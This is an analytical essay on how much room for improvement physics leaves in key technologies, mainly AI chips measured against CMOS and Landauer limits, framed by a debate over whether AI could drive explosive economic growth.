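# How Much Room for Improvement Is Left in Semiconductors and Other Key Technologies

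## What the claim says and how room for improvement is measured

Physical limits restrict how much a technology can improve. A heat engine can turn only part of its heat into work, an electric motor can deliver no more energy than it takes in, and a silicon transistor cannot be smaller than an atom. A technology's headroom on a given measure is the ratio of the best performance such a limit allows to the best achieved so far. Engineers use headroom to decide where effort is worthwhile. Economists, forecasters and AI researchers also use it when they debate how fast the world economy could grow once machines can do most of the work people do now.

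Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, contrast the economist Daron Acemoglu's view in that dispute, that AI will add less than 2 percent to US output over ten years, with forecasts of world growth above 30 percent a year, and they see no sign of convergence. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Predicting Long-Term Technological Change*, think the dispute over AI's importance is fundamentally philosophical and stems from different views of how technology has changed and will change, rather than from disagreement about the technologies themselves. They may be right about much of it, but whether chips, motors and solar cells are nearly as good as physics permits is a narrower question, and calculation and measurement can answer a good part of it.

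### Transformative AI and explosive growth

Holden Karnofsky introduced the term "transformative AI" in 2016 at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving. In *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, he defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition is loose, and Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, conceded that most people who encounter it misunderstand it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) adds that it is far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would consist of.

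Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, set the threshold for explosive growth at 30 percent a year in gross world product, the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. Gross world product has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900. According to the *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, the economy doubles every 20 to 30 years at that pace and would double every two or three years at 30 percent. The full version of Davidson's study at Open Philanthropy cites Ajeya Cotra, who also defines transformative AI in terms of growth, as AI that makes gross world product grow by roughly 20 to 30 percent a year.

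Explosive growth and transformative AI are better treated separately, because a person can expect one without the other. The Foundation for American Innovation's essay *The limits to explosive growth* predicts an intelligence explosion and a radically different future, but rejects forecasts of explosive growth. Even a completely successful argument from technological limits could leave the case for transformative AI, in Karnofsky's sense, unchanged, because the argument is about the growth rate.

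### The argument from limits

The version of the argument examined here comes from the writer Magnus Vinding. His *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* (2021) gives five reasons: most economists do not expect a growth explosion, innovation has slowed, Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) is ending, supercomputers are improving more slowly than they used to, and many technologies cannot become orders of magnitude more efficient. As examples of the last, he cites electric pumps and motors, which are around 90 percent efficient, and the best solar panels, which are above 40 percent.

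The remark about motors goes back to the physicist Tom Murphy, whose post *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011) on the blog Do the Math also puts the efficiency of battery charging, hydroelectric power and electricity transmission near 90 percent. Murphy then estimated how much the whole energy system could improve. Heat engines, mostly in power stations and cars, burn about two-thirds of the energy that the United States uses. Their maximum efficiency is (T_h − T_c)/T_h, where T_h is the absolute temperature of the hot part and T_c that of the surroundings. An engine running between 1,500 kelvin and room temperature could therefore be at most 80 percent efficient, and real engines fall well short of their theoretical maximum. Ideal heat pumps could cut the energy used for direct heating tenfold, but direct heating is only a tenth of the energy budget, so society's total use would fall by only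 9 percent. Murphy concluded that an overall improvement by a factor of two is about the most to hope for, though he allowed that others might prefer three or four.

Vinding's other main support is the economist Robert Gordon, who argues from history. In *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012), Gordon listed changes that an economy can make only once: from the horse to the jet, from carried water to running water, from rooms that were cold in winter and hot in summer to an even indoor temperature, and from the farm to the city. In Prospect's *The end of economic growth*, he called the century up to 1970 unrepeatable for this reason. For example, motor vehicles went from nonexistent to nearly universal, as a review for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics recounts, and after that improvements could only be incremental.

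Written out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Key technologies are already close to the best performance possible.
2. Economic growth depends on improving those technologies.
3. So AI, however capable, cannot speed growth up by much.

This is a starker claim than any Vinding made. He offers limits as one consideration among several and concludes only that a growth explosion is not the most likely outcome. He also argues against growth rates "orders of magnitude higher" than today's, whereas Davidson's threshold is only one order of magnitude higher. An economy that doubled every two months would grow by 6,300 percent a year, and a bottleneck that prevented this might still allow growth of 30 percent.

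The argument depends on premise 2 more than it seems to. The premise rests on Vinding's contrast between two pictures of growth. In one, human thinking is by far the main constraint on technology, so machines that think better than people would remove that constraint. In the other, which he favours, thinking is one bottleneck among many, alongside instruments, mines, factories and power stations. He points out that machines have outdone people at calculation since about 1950, yet growth has slowed since the 1960s. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding expects that if a million times as many agents worked on improving software, they would soon run short of hardware production and energy.

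That is a serious point, but it concerns supply, which can grow without any device getting better. Coefficient Giving describes gross world product as the number of people multiplied by their average income, so doubling the people at a constant income doubles the product. Similarly, a second factory identical to the first adds as much output as the first did, provided that the inputs are available. Premise 2 therefore needs the stronger reading that growth depends on *improving* the technologies, and that building more of them is not enough. Vinding argues that once efficiency stops rising, each further expansion costs more than people are used to paying, and the capital to pay for it also grows more slowly. Whether he is right depends on costs and rates of construction, which efficiency figures don't measure.

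### The measure, the limit and the time allowed

Nobody can check a claim of "modest room for improvement" until someone specifies what is to improve, by when, and against which limit it is measured.

Penn State's *Efficiency of Energy Conversion Devices* gives the standard definition of efficiency, which is useful energy output as a share of total energy input. For an electric motor, this can never exceed 100 percent. A motor that is 90 percent efficient draws 100 watts to deliver 90, while a perfect motor would draw only 90. The headroom in energy use, meaning the most that any human or AI inventor could improve it, is therefore a factor of 100/90, or about 1.11.

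The figure of 1.11 does not limit other measures of the same motor. The motor gives off 10 watts of waste heat. At 99 percent efficiency and the same output it would give off 0.9 watts, an elevenfold improvement, and this ratio rises without bound as efficiency approaches 100 percent. Its price depends on copper, magnets, labour and the scale of the factory, and could fall by a factor of ten while the efficiency stayed at 90 percent. Its weight could also fall, which would make it useful in machines that cannot carry it today. The number of motors in use can grow too, and a thousand motors do a thousand times the work of one if there is electricity to run them. All of these measures have limits, set by things like the strength of materials or the supply of energy, but each limit has to be worked out separately.

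The choice of limit matters as much. A physical limit, such as the ceiling on heat engine efficiency, holds whatever the design, while a paradigm limit holds only for one way of building the thing, and a different design may escape it. In an example from Murphy's post, a petrol car with a 20 percent efficient engine has little left to gain as a petrol car, but a battery and an electric motor might turn about 70 percent of their energy into motion, 3.5 times as much. Murphy cautions that if a fossil-fuel power station supplies the electricity, the efficiency from fuel to road drops to about 25 percent, which removes most of the gain. The answer therefore also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. In *The future of growth*, Vinding separates the limits of silicon transistors, which he thinks are close, from the ultimate theoretical limits on computation, and says only that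 it is unclear whether another paradigm will take over.

Gordon's examples mostly involve neither sort of limit. Airliners have not become faster since the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958, and now fly somewhat slower, which Gordon himself attributes to the need to save fuel. Much faster travel is physically possible, but at a price passengers will not pay. Indoor temperature stopped improving because people are comfortable, and urbanisation has to stop when everyone lives in a city. Gordon is right that such gains cannot come twice, but they are little evidence of how far technology could go where people still want more and would pay for it, such as in cheaper energy or better medicine.

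How quickly the room for improvement can be used also matters. Murphy roughly estimates that overall efficiency rises by 1 percent a year, so a remaining factor of two would take about 70 years to use up. That factor is small compared with explosive growth, since ten years at 30 percent a year would multiply output by nearly 14. If output rose in step with the energy that does useful work, doubled efficiency would supply a factor of two, and the remaining factor of seven would have to come from more energy, unless the economy shifted towards things that need little of it. Murphy doubts that such a shift could go on indefinitely, and his arithmetic is hard to fault as long as food, heat and transport keep some minimum share of the economy. But he was asking whether growth can last for ever, and a burst of ten or twenty years needs only a large, finite multiple. Even a thousandfold room for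 improvement might add little to growth in the next decade if it took a century to use.

### A ceiling, a slowdown and rising effort

Vinding's list of reasons mixes three findings that need different evidence: that a ceiling is near, that progress has slowed, and that each further step takes more work. Each can be true without the others.

To show that a ceiling is near, one has to calculate the limit and compare the best device with it. The past record is not enough. Suppose a device's efficiency has grown by a tenth every year and is now 80 percent. Nothing in that record suggests a slowdown, but the device can keep up this rate for only two more years, because a third would take it past 100 percent.

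Long records of performance or output can show that progress has slowed, but not why. In Gordon's figures, output per head in the United States doubled in the 28 years from 1929 to 1957 and again in the 31 years to 1988. He then sketches a future in which the next doubling takes about a century from 2007, though he calls this a fantasy meant to provoke. As a reviewer in The New York Review of Books noted, he is predicting slower growth in living standards, not a fall in them. He attributes much of the slowing he expects to what he calls headwinds, including an ageing population, weak schooling, inequality and debt, none of which is a limit on what machines can do. Similarly, airliners have gone decades without getting faster, though they are nowhere near a physical barrier.

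Rising effort is the hardest to see, because improvement can stay steady while effort grows. If a technology keeps improving at 5 percent a year while the number of people working on it doubles, research productivity has halved. A chart of performance will not show that decline without a count of the inputs. The study by Nicholas Bloom and co-authors that Vinding cites under the heading of slowing innovation compares research effort with the improvement it produces.

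How much AI could help depends heavily on which of the three is true. No amount of research can get a motor past 100 percent efficiency. Research could overcome a paradigm limit by finding another design, though that may be slow. If the only problem is that each step takes more work than the last, a large supply of artificial researchers might keep progress going. A slowdown could have any of these causes, or one that research does not affect, such as passengers preferring cheap tickets to fast flights.

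## What physics allows for computer chips

Engineers measure a chip's efficiency by how many operations it performs per joule. A percentage, like the one used for motors, isn't useful for chips because even an excellent chip turns practically all of its electricity into heat. In AI the usual operation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, so efficiency is measured in FLOP per joule (FLOP/J). The least energy that an operation can use determines the limit on efficiency.

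### Where a chip's energy goes

Nearly all processors today use a transistor technology called CMOS, in which a point in the circuit stands for a 1 when it holds electric charge and for a 0 when it does not. To change a bit, the circuit has to move charge. If part of a circuit has capacitance C, meaning that it holds C units of charge per volt, charging it from a supply at voltage V takes CV² of energy. Half of this energy turns into heat during charging, and the other half turns into heat when the circuit later drains the charge.

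Transistors and the wires between them have capacitance, so changing their voltage takes energy. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) lists typical amounts: switching one logic gate takes between 0.1 and 100 femtojoules (10^-15 joules), a 16-bit FLOP about 150, sending a single bit across the chip 600, and reading a single bit from external memory about 5,000. Moving data can therefore take far more energy than computing with it.

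Wires have also come to account for a larger share of chips' energy use. A transistor's energy use falls in proportion to the square of its width, but a centimetre of wire has about the same capacitance at any scale, and a modern chip contains kilometres of wire. Ho and colleagues cite a 2004 finding that wires accounted for about half of chips' switching power, and think the share has grown since.

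The remaining source of power consumption is leakage, the small current that flows through a transistor even when it is off. With older flat transistors, which leaked about 10 billionths of an ampere each, the 80 billion transistors of NVIDIA's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, would together waste 520 watts, compared with the 700 watts the whole chip draws. Chipmakers avoided this with the FinFET, a transistor built around a raised fin of silicon. 80 billion FinFETs together waste only about a hundredth of a watt. Ho and colleagues therefore leave leakage out of their final model, after checking that it would matter only in their most optimistic cases.

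### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit must release a minimum amount of heat in any device. A standard explanation uses a bit stored as a single gas molecule in a box with a partition down the middle. The molecule is on the left for a 0 and on the right for a 1. Erasing the bit means putting the molecule on the left without knowing where it started.

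In both cases, we can use the same procedure, removing the partition and then pushing a piston in from the right until only the left half of the box remains. At absolute temperature T, one molecule in a volume v exerts a pressure of k_B T/v, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Adding up pressure times change in volume, from the full box to half of it, shows that the piston does k_B T ln 2 of work. If the temperature stays the same, the molecule's energy does too, so all of this work must have left the box as heat.

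The result holds for any memory, not just a molecule in a box. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, which lowers the memory's entropy by k_B ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much, which at temperature T requires at least k_B T ln 2 of heat. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the limit is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits. Even the most efficient gate in the list above uses about 35,000 times the limit each time it switches.

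Cooling the chip does not reduce the total energy an erasure takes. At a tenth of room temperature, an erasure releases a tenth of the heat, but even an ideal refrigerator would use all the energy saved to pump that heat out to the room.

Ho and colleagues give the limit as 4 × 10^-21 joules, which is k_B T without the factor ln 2. This slip does not affect their result, because they take the energy of a transistor switch from a range of published estimates rather than calculating it from this limit.

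### How much better CMOS could get

The Landauer limit is a physical limit. Ho and colleagues aimed to estimate, to within a factor of ten, the paradigm limit, which is the best that CMOS chips could do if engineers optimised them only for energy use. They assume ordinary operating temperatures and four-bit numbers. Shorter numbers need less energy, and developers can train neural networks with eight or even four bits. The energy per operation is then the sum of the energy used by the transistors and the wires.

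For transistors alone, the limit is

FLOP/J = 1 / (Q_S × N_T),

where Q_S is the heat from one transistor switch and N_T the number of switches per operation. For wires alone, it is

FLOP/J = 1 / (C_L × L × N × V²),

where C_L is the capacitance per metre of wire, L the average length of a wire, N the number of wires charged per operation, and V the voltage.

| Quantity | Most favourable value | Least favourable value |
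|---|---|---|
| Heat per switch, Q_S | 3 × 10^-20 J | 10^-18 J |
| Switches per operation, N_T | 30 | 3,000 |
| Capacitance per metre, C_L | 2 × 10^-11 F | 2 × 10^-10 F |
| Wire length, L | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Wires per operation, N | 30 | 3,000 |
| Voltage, V | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

The range for Q_S starts at about ten times the Landauer limit, because a transistor has to hold its bit reliably against thermal motion. For N_T, Ho and colleagues count the 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders in a four-bit multiplier, which need 368 transistors, or perhaps 300 in a tight design. Typically only a tenth of a chip's transistors switch in a given cycle, which gives the figure of 30. The figure of 3,000 assumes that all 300 switch and that control circuitry multiplies the count by ten. The tenfold overhead is based on the H100, which has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation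 it completes per clock cycle. Even if only a third of these work on 16-bit arithmetic, that third is still about ten times as many as a simple 16-bit multiplier needs.

Capacitance per metre has barely changed in 15 years, so Ho and colleagues use today's value as their pessimistic bound and a tenfold improvement as their optimistic one. They estimate wire length from the spacing between transistors. In the H100, the wire per transistor seems to be about five times the spacing, and they assume that this ratio will persist as the spacing shrinks. Their widest spacing, 38 nanometres, is the industry roadmap's projection for 2037, and their narrowest, 2.5 nanometres, is based on estimates of the smallest possible transistor. Theory permits voltages as low as 0.036 volts, but at that level a transistor would carry only about four times as much current when on as when off, and correcting the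 resulting errors would use up the energy saved. They therefore set their lower limit at 0.1 volts.

Transistors alone would allow between 3.3 × 10^14 and 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP/J. The printed range for wires is 1.5 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^18, but the values in the table give 2.4 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^19. The printed upper figure looks like a misprint, since the section on leakage uses 10^19.

To combine these ranges, Ho and colleagues ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value for each quantity from its range and calculates the total energy. It picks values on a logarithmic scale, so a count between 30 and 300 is as likely as one between 300 and 3,000. Capacitance, wire length and voltage may depend on one another in unknown ways, so the simulation also varies how strongly they move together or in opposite directions. This widens the spread of results. The geometric mean is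 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit FLOP/J, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or about a factor of five in either direction.

As a check, a hand calculation using the logarithmic midpoint of every range gives about 5 × 10^-17 joules per operation each for transistors and wires, or 9 × 10^15 FLOP/J overall. The simulated mean is about half that because in most draws one of the two uses much more energy than the other and accounts for most of the total. Neither transistors nor wires are clearly the bottleneck, so at the midpoint, better transistors alone would improve efficiency by at most about a factor of two.

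The H100 has no four-bit mode, so comparing it with the four-bit limit requires converting that limit to 16 bits. The work in a simple multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation should use 16 times as much energy as a four-bit one, which puts the 16-bit limit at 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP/J. The H100 performs about 10^15 16-bit operations per second at 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10^12 per joule. The limit is therefore about 207 times the H100's efficiency, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 40 to 1,000 times.

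Ho and colleagues estimate a 50 percent chance that improvement will stop after a further factor of 207. That estimate is only as reliable as the input ranges, which are judgements. The model also counts only the wires inside the arithmetic unit, not the much longer ones to memory. A complete processor that has to fetch its data would fall short of the limit for that reason alone.

### The best chips of 2026

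The H100 is no longer the best chip. NVIDIA lists Rubin, which is two generations newer, at a peak of 35 × 10^15 "dense" four-bit operations per second. The more prominent figure of 50 × 10^15 is "sparse", meaning that it also counts multiplications that the chip can skip. The table below uses the 1,800 watts per chip that NVIDIA assumes in its performance projections.

| Number format | Rubin's peak (FLOP/J) | CMOS limit (FLOP/J) | Headroom |
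|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 1.9 × 10^13 | 4.7 × 10^15 | 240 |
| 8-bit | 9.7 × 10^12 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 120 |
| 16-bit | 2.2 × 10^12 | 2.9 × 10^14 | 130 |

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* puts Rubin's power at 2,300 watts instead, which would raise its headroom to about 310 at four bits and 170 at 16 bits if the peak speeds stayed the same. AMD's rival chip, the MI455X (July 2026), is somewhat faster, at 40.3 × 10^15 four-bit operations per second. AMD has not published its power, but ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026) puts it above 2,000 watts. At exactly 2,000 watts, its headroom would be about 230 at four bits and 120 at 16 bits, much like Rubin's.

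Only the 16-bit figure can be compared directly with the 2023 result, and it has fallen from 207 to about 130. The four-bit headroom is higher because real chips gain less from short numbers than the model allows. In theory, going from 16 bits to four saves a factor of 16, but Rubin speeds up by a factor of less than nine. All of these figures are subject to the simulation's factor-of-five uncertainty, so the four-bit headroom could plausibly be 50 or 1,200.

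These are also peak figures for a chip on its own. NVIDIA's *DGX Rubin NVL8*, a server with eight Rubin chips, draws about 24 kilowatts. Based on the whole server's power, the four-bit headroom is 400. Real workloads also seldom run at peak speed. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, uses 10^12 FLOP/J as a fair figure for AI hardware in use in 2026, after allowing for memory, networks, cooling and idle time. Better software and system design could recover some of that loss without changing the transistor.

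*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) puts the energy floor for CMOS at around 100 femtojoules per operation and cites a 2023 paper by Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu among its sources. But that paper's central estimate is 0.2 femtojoules for a four-bit operation and about 3.4 for a 16-bit one. By NVIDIA's figures, Rubin already uses about 50 femtojoules per four-bit operation, so 100 cannot be the floor for arithmetic at that precision.

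### From CMOS to the Landauer limit

Moving beyond CMOS greatly raises the ceiling on energy efficiency. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Forethought, 2025), a rough research note, estimates how far present chips are from the Landauer limit. An operation that combines two eight-bit numbers into one erases eight bits, which the note rounds up to ten per FLOP to allow for intermediate steps. The Landauer limit allows 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule, so the ceiling is 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J. Today's chips achieve about 10^13 FLOP/J, which leaves room for improvement by a factor of about three million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

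The comparison has to use the same number format on both sides. Sharma warns that comparing bit operations with FLOPs is only qualitative, because one FLOP involves many bit operations. Here both figures are for eight-bit operations, and Rubin's peak is 9.7 × 10^12 FLOP/J. Using a four-bit or 16-bit figure for today's chips would change the answer by a factor of two to five, which is small compared with three million.

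The other assumptions matter more. At eight bits, Forethought's ceiling is roughly 30,000 times the CMOS limit. Based on Ho and colleagues' midpoints, a factor of about 60 comes from the energy of each switch, 120 from the number of switches, and four from the wires and the spread of the simulation.

The factor of 60 is largely due to the need for reliability. A bit keeps its value because an energy barrier separates the 0 from the 1, and the chance that thermal motion flips it is roughly e^(-E/k_B T) for a barrier of height E. With a barrier of k_B T ln 2, that chance is one half, so the bit would be useless for storing information. The H100, switching a tenth of its transistors in each cycle, makes about 1.5 × 10^19 switches a second. By this formula, keeping errors below one a year would require a barrier about 90 times the Landauer limit. AI software can tolerate some errors, so a lower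 barrier might be enough. Still, an ordinary chip loses the barrier energy with every switch, and Ho and colleagues think that the need for reliability raises energy use by one to two orders of magnitude.

Ten erased bits per FLOP is also too few for an ordinary circuit. A multiplier for eight-bit numbers, built like the four-bit one above, contains 64 AND gates, 48 full adders and 8 half adders. Each gate and adder overwrites at least one bit, so a multiplication erases more than 100 bits. The count could fall to ten only if the circuit cleared its intermediate results without erasing them.

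Together, the two corrections reduce the room for improvement in ordinary, irreversible chips from 6.5 orders of magnitude to between 3.5 and 4.5, a factor of about 3,000 to 30,000. Accounting for wires would reduce it further. The full 6.5 orders of magnitude are physically possible only for a machine that recovers the energy of its barriers and clears up its intermediate results, which is most of what reversible computing requires.

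### Reversible computing

Landauer's argument applies to lost information. If every step of a computation can run backwards, no two states merge into one, and the limit does not apply. An ordinary AND gate can't be run backwards, because three different pairs of inputs produce a 0. A gate that keeps its inputs alongside its output can be, but such gates soon fill the machine with leftover values. The machine therefore copies out the final answer and then runs the whole computation in reverse, which returns the leftovers to their blank starting state.

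Reversible logic saves energy only if the circuit also moves its charge gradually, which engineers call adiabatic operation. When the voltage rises slowly to V over a time t, the loss in charging a part with resistance R and capacitance C is about CV² × RC/t, so doubling the time halves the heat. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes a design tool for such circuits, explains that reversible logic and adiabatic operation go together because charge can return to the supply only along a conducting path, which exists only if the circuit un-computes its state. In practice, a circuit that erases a bit therefore loses the full switching energy, which is at least tens of thousands of times the Landauer limit. Reversible designs could thus save energy long before ordinary chips approach that limit.

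The main drawback is lower speed. Hannah Earley, the chief technology officer of a start-up called Vaire, told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts energy by a factor of four. This refers to energy used per second. Because the chip also does half as much work per second, each operation uses half as much energy, which agrees with the one-for-one trade between speed and energy per operation in *RENESIS*. Two half-speed chips can match the output of one full-speed chip with half the electricity, but the second chip adds to the purchase cost. Reversible circuits also need extra lines to hold the leftover values and extra steps to un-compute them. *RENESIS* therefore suggests that the approach suits highly repetitive calculations that keep the hardware busy.

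Prototypes have shown that the principle works, with modest savings so far. In May 2025 Vaire claimed a 50 percent energy saving in initial tests (Kahn 2025, *Startup working on ‘reversible computing’ chip for AI*). Its test chip, Ice River, used around 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of 1.77 for a bank of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, at 500 million cycles per second. Of the two, only the adder does any computing. If the factor means ordinary energy use divided by actual use, the adder's saving is 29 percent, which agrees with Science News.

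A 30 percent saving is small compared with the factor of 100 or more that ordinary CMOS may still have left. But Ice River only partly tested what reversible logic can do. In eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy*, Earley said that the company had put most of its effort into the resonator, which stores recovered energy between cycles, and had kept the logic simple and unoptimised. Vaire intends its next chip to compete on performance, power and area. Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* describes the company's silicon as proof of concept, not a commercial product. A 30 percent saving on an adder is weak evidence for Vaire's stated "deep belief that all computation will be reversible in 15 years".

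Other work is at the design stage. RENESIS converts an ordinary circuit description into a reversible one, in any of eight design families, and shows whether the energy each circuit recovers outweighs the extra hardware. *Scaling up Reversible Logic with HKI Superconducting Inductors* (2025) includes a spreadsheet for planning reversible versions of CMOS circuits around superconducting inductors, coils that can store energy with very little loss.

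### Optical, analogue and superconducting chips

Ho and colleagues define CMOS by a list of assumptions, and each rival technology departs from at least one of them. One is that chips represent information as electron charge. Optical links use light instead, so they don't have to charge a long wire for every bit, but converting between electrical signals and light takes energy. Superconducting circuits carry signals through wires without resistance, but they have to be kept far below ordinary temperatures, so any fair comparison has to include the electricity used for refrigeration.

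In an analogue chip, a voltage or current can represent an entire number instead of a single digital bit, and the physics of the circuit does the arithmetic. Aifer, Belateche and colleagues (2025) write in *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* that a multiplication that takes tens to hundreds of transistors on a conventional chip may take only a handful of components on an analogue one. Many analogue designs also compute inside the memory, so they do not have to move data to a separate processor. Some chips can run at lower voltages because they are not required to produce the same output every time for the same input.

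These savings are hard to realise in a complete machine. In Katti and colleagues' comparison, IBM's HERMES, an analogue research chip that computes in memory, performs 2.5 to 9.8 trillion operations per joule, depending on precision, while the H100 performs 5.65 trillion. They attribute HERMES's limitations mainly to its memory cells, which vary from one to the next and store too few values in a given area. Amdahl's law also limits the gains, as Aifer and colleagues note. If a special chip can take over a fraction x of a program's running time, the whole program can speed up by at most a factor of 1/(1 − x). When the chip takes over 90 percent of the running time, the program can run at most ten times faster, even if the chip is infinitely fast. A similar bound holds for energy.

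### Feasibility, price and time

These calculations don't show how to build a chip. At the midpoint of Ho and colleagues' ranges, transistors are about 10 nanometres apart and run at about 0.24 volts, while the industry roadmap they cite projects a spacing of 38 nanometres and 0.6 volts by 2037. Physics may allow the smaller, lower-voltage transistors, but nobody has shown how to mass-produce billions of them with every one working, and a formula for energy per operation doesn't account for manufacturing defects.

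A ceiling calculated for one technology may also not apply to later ones. Ho and colleagues recall a forecast that the technology of 2005 could reach at most about 10^10 64-bit operations per joule. El Capitan, a 2024 supercomputer, sustains 5.9 × 10^10, by Sharma's figures. The technology had changed in the meantime, so this does not refute the forecast, but anyone who had taken it as the ceiling for all computing would have been wrong by a factor of about six.

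Most of the cost of using an H100 in 2023 was the chip itself, which cost about $30,000. Electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000, so a perfectly efficient H100 would have cut the total by less than a tenth. Running two reversible chips at half speed instead of one at full speed would have meant spending another $30,000 to save $1,500. Energy will determine the price of computation only once chips become cheap. At 2023 electricity prices, a chip that reached the CMOS limit and cost nothing to make would deliver about 2,200 times as much computation per dollar as the H100 did. In any given year, the gap between the actual improvement and 2,200 times will depend mostly on factories, profit margins and how long chips last.

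These calculations don't predict when chips will reach the limit. If efficiency kept doubling every 2.7 years, the rate that Ho and colleagues cite for recent AI hardware, the 240-fold improvement still possible over Rubin at four bits would take about 21 years. The factor-of-five uncertainty would shift that by about six years in either direction. A large number of AI researchers might reach the limit sooner, or CMOS might stall well before it because the next factory costs too much.

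## What chip roadmaps and measured performance show

Performance records and industry plans are a better guide than physics to how soon chipmakers will run out of room to improve CMOS. Vinding relies on two such records, which show that Moore's law and the growth of supercomputer performance have both slowed.

### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling about every year. The pace later settled at about every two years. Moore was counting the transistors on whichever chip had the lowest cost per transistor, so cost was part of the observation from the start. The pattern became known as Moore's Law, though no law of physics requires it. *The end of Moore's Law?*, an essay by Kressel published by the OECD, describes it as a doubling of transistor density roughly every two years, with each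 transistor getting correspondingly cheaper.

For about three decades, smaller transistors were also faster and used less energy, under a rule that the engineer Robert Dennard set out in 1974. If a transistor's dimensions and voltage all shrink by 30 percent, twice as many transistors fit in the same area. The energy needed for each switch is capacitance times the square of the voltage. Capacitance falls to 0.7 of its old value and the square of the voltage to about half, so each switch needs only about a third as much energy. Each transistor can also switch 1.4 times as often, and at that rate it uses half as much power as before. A chip with twice as many transistors can therefore run 1.4 times as fast without getting hotter.

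Dennard scaling broke down in the mid-2000s because voltage could no longer fall in proportion to transistor size. At lower voltages, transistors do not turn off completely, and the leakage had begun to waste too much power. If the voltage in the example stays fixed, the energy per switch falls only to 0.7 of its old value, and the chip with twice as many transistors gives off 1.4 times as much heat even at the old clock speed. Designers could keep adding transistors but could no longer speed them all up, so they turned to many processors working in parallel, which suits graphics and neural networks better than most other software.

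### Clock speed, price and memory

Clock speeds have been flat since 2004, according to a 2023 essay on AI hardware in the magazine Asterisk. The essay also includes figures from the consultancy International Business Strategies in which the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, with the 28-nanometre generation of chips, and has risen since. (These names are labels for generations, and recent ones, such as "3 nanometre", do not match the size of any part of the chip.) Kressel agrees that unit costs have started to rise. Patterning such small features takes special ultraviolet light sources and repeated exposures, and the factories cost more than $10 billion each. If the consultancy's figures are right, Moore's law in its original sense, which included price, ended about 15 years ago.

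The memory on the processor chip, called SRAM, has also nearly stopped shrinking. An SRAM cell is exactly the same size in N3E, a 3-nanometre process of the chipmaker TSMC, as in the older 5-nanometre N5, according to the trade publication WikiChip Fuse, cited in *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, a blogger's review of his own 2021 forecasts. TSMC and Intel both claim 38 megabits per square millimetre for their next processes, a gain of just under 20 percent. Logic density has improved more, and the densest 3-nanometre chips hold about 35 percent more transistors per unit area than their predecessors. DRAM, the cheaper memory on separate chips, now doubles in density about once a decade.

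The speed of moving data to and from memory has fallen even further behind. According to Asterisk, processors' peak speed rose by a factor of 90,000 in 20 years, while DRAM bandwidth rose by a factor of 30. Faster arithmetic helps little when a processor has to wait for data.

### The Top500 list

Since 1993 the Top500 project has ranked the world's 500 fastest supercomputers twice a year by how quickly they solve a large system of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. Vinding observes that the performance of the 500th machine fell below its exponential trend in 2010, and that of the fastest machine and the whole list did so around 2013. By 2021 all 500 machines together were slower than the fastest one alone would have been on the old trend. The project's organisers also described "a flattening performance growth curve" (TOP500, 2020).

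Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC*, also find a clear break in 2013. Performance on the list had been growing faster than Moore's law, and after the break it kept growing exponentially, but only at the pace of Moore's law. An earlier study they cite attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling. The break is therefore good evidence that one source of improvement had run out, but weaker evidence that Moore's law was about to end.

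The five years since Vinding's essay provide another test. The table compares the list he would have seen, TOP500 (2021), with TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). A petaflop is 10^15 operations per second, and an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops. For comparison, doubling every two years is growth of 41 percent a year.

| Measure | June 2021 | June 2026 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 machines | 2.79 exaflops | 18.73 exaflops | 46% |
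| Fastest machine | 442 petaflops | 2,198 petaflops | 38% |
| 500th machine | 1.51 petaflops | 2.66 petaflops | 12% |
| Best efficiency (billion FLOP/J) | 29.7 | 73.3 | 20% |
| Best score on HPCG, a memory-heavy test | 16 petaflops | 22 petaflops | 7% |

The total had grown by only 26 percent in the year before Vinding wrote, so its growth sped up afterwards instead of continuing to slow, though it did not return to the pre-2013 trend.

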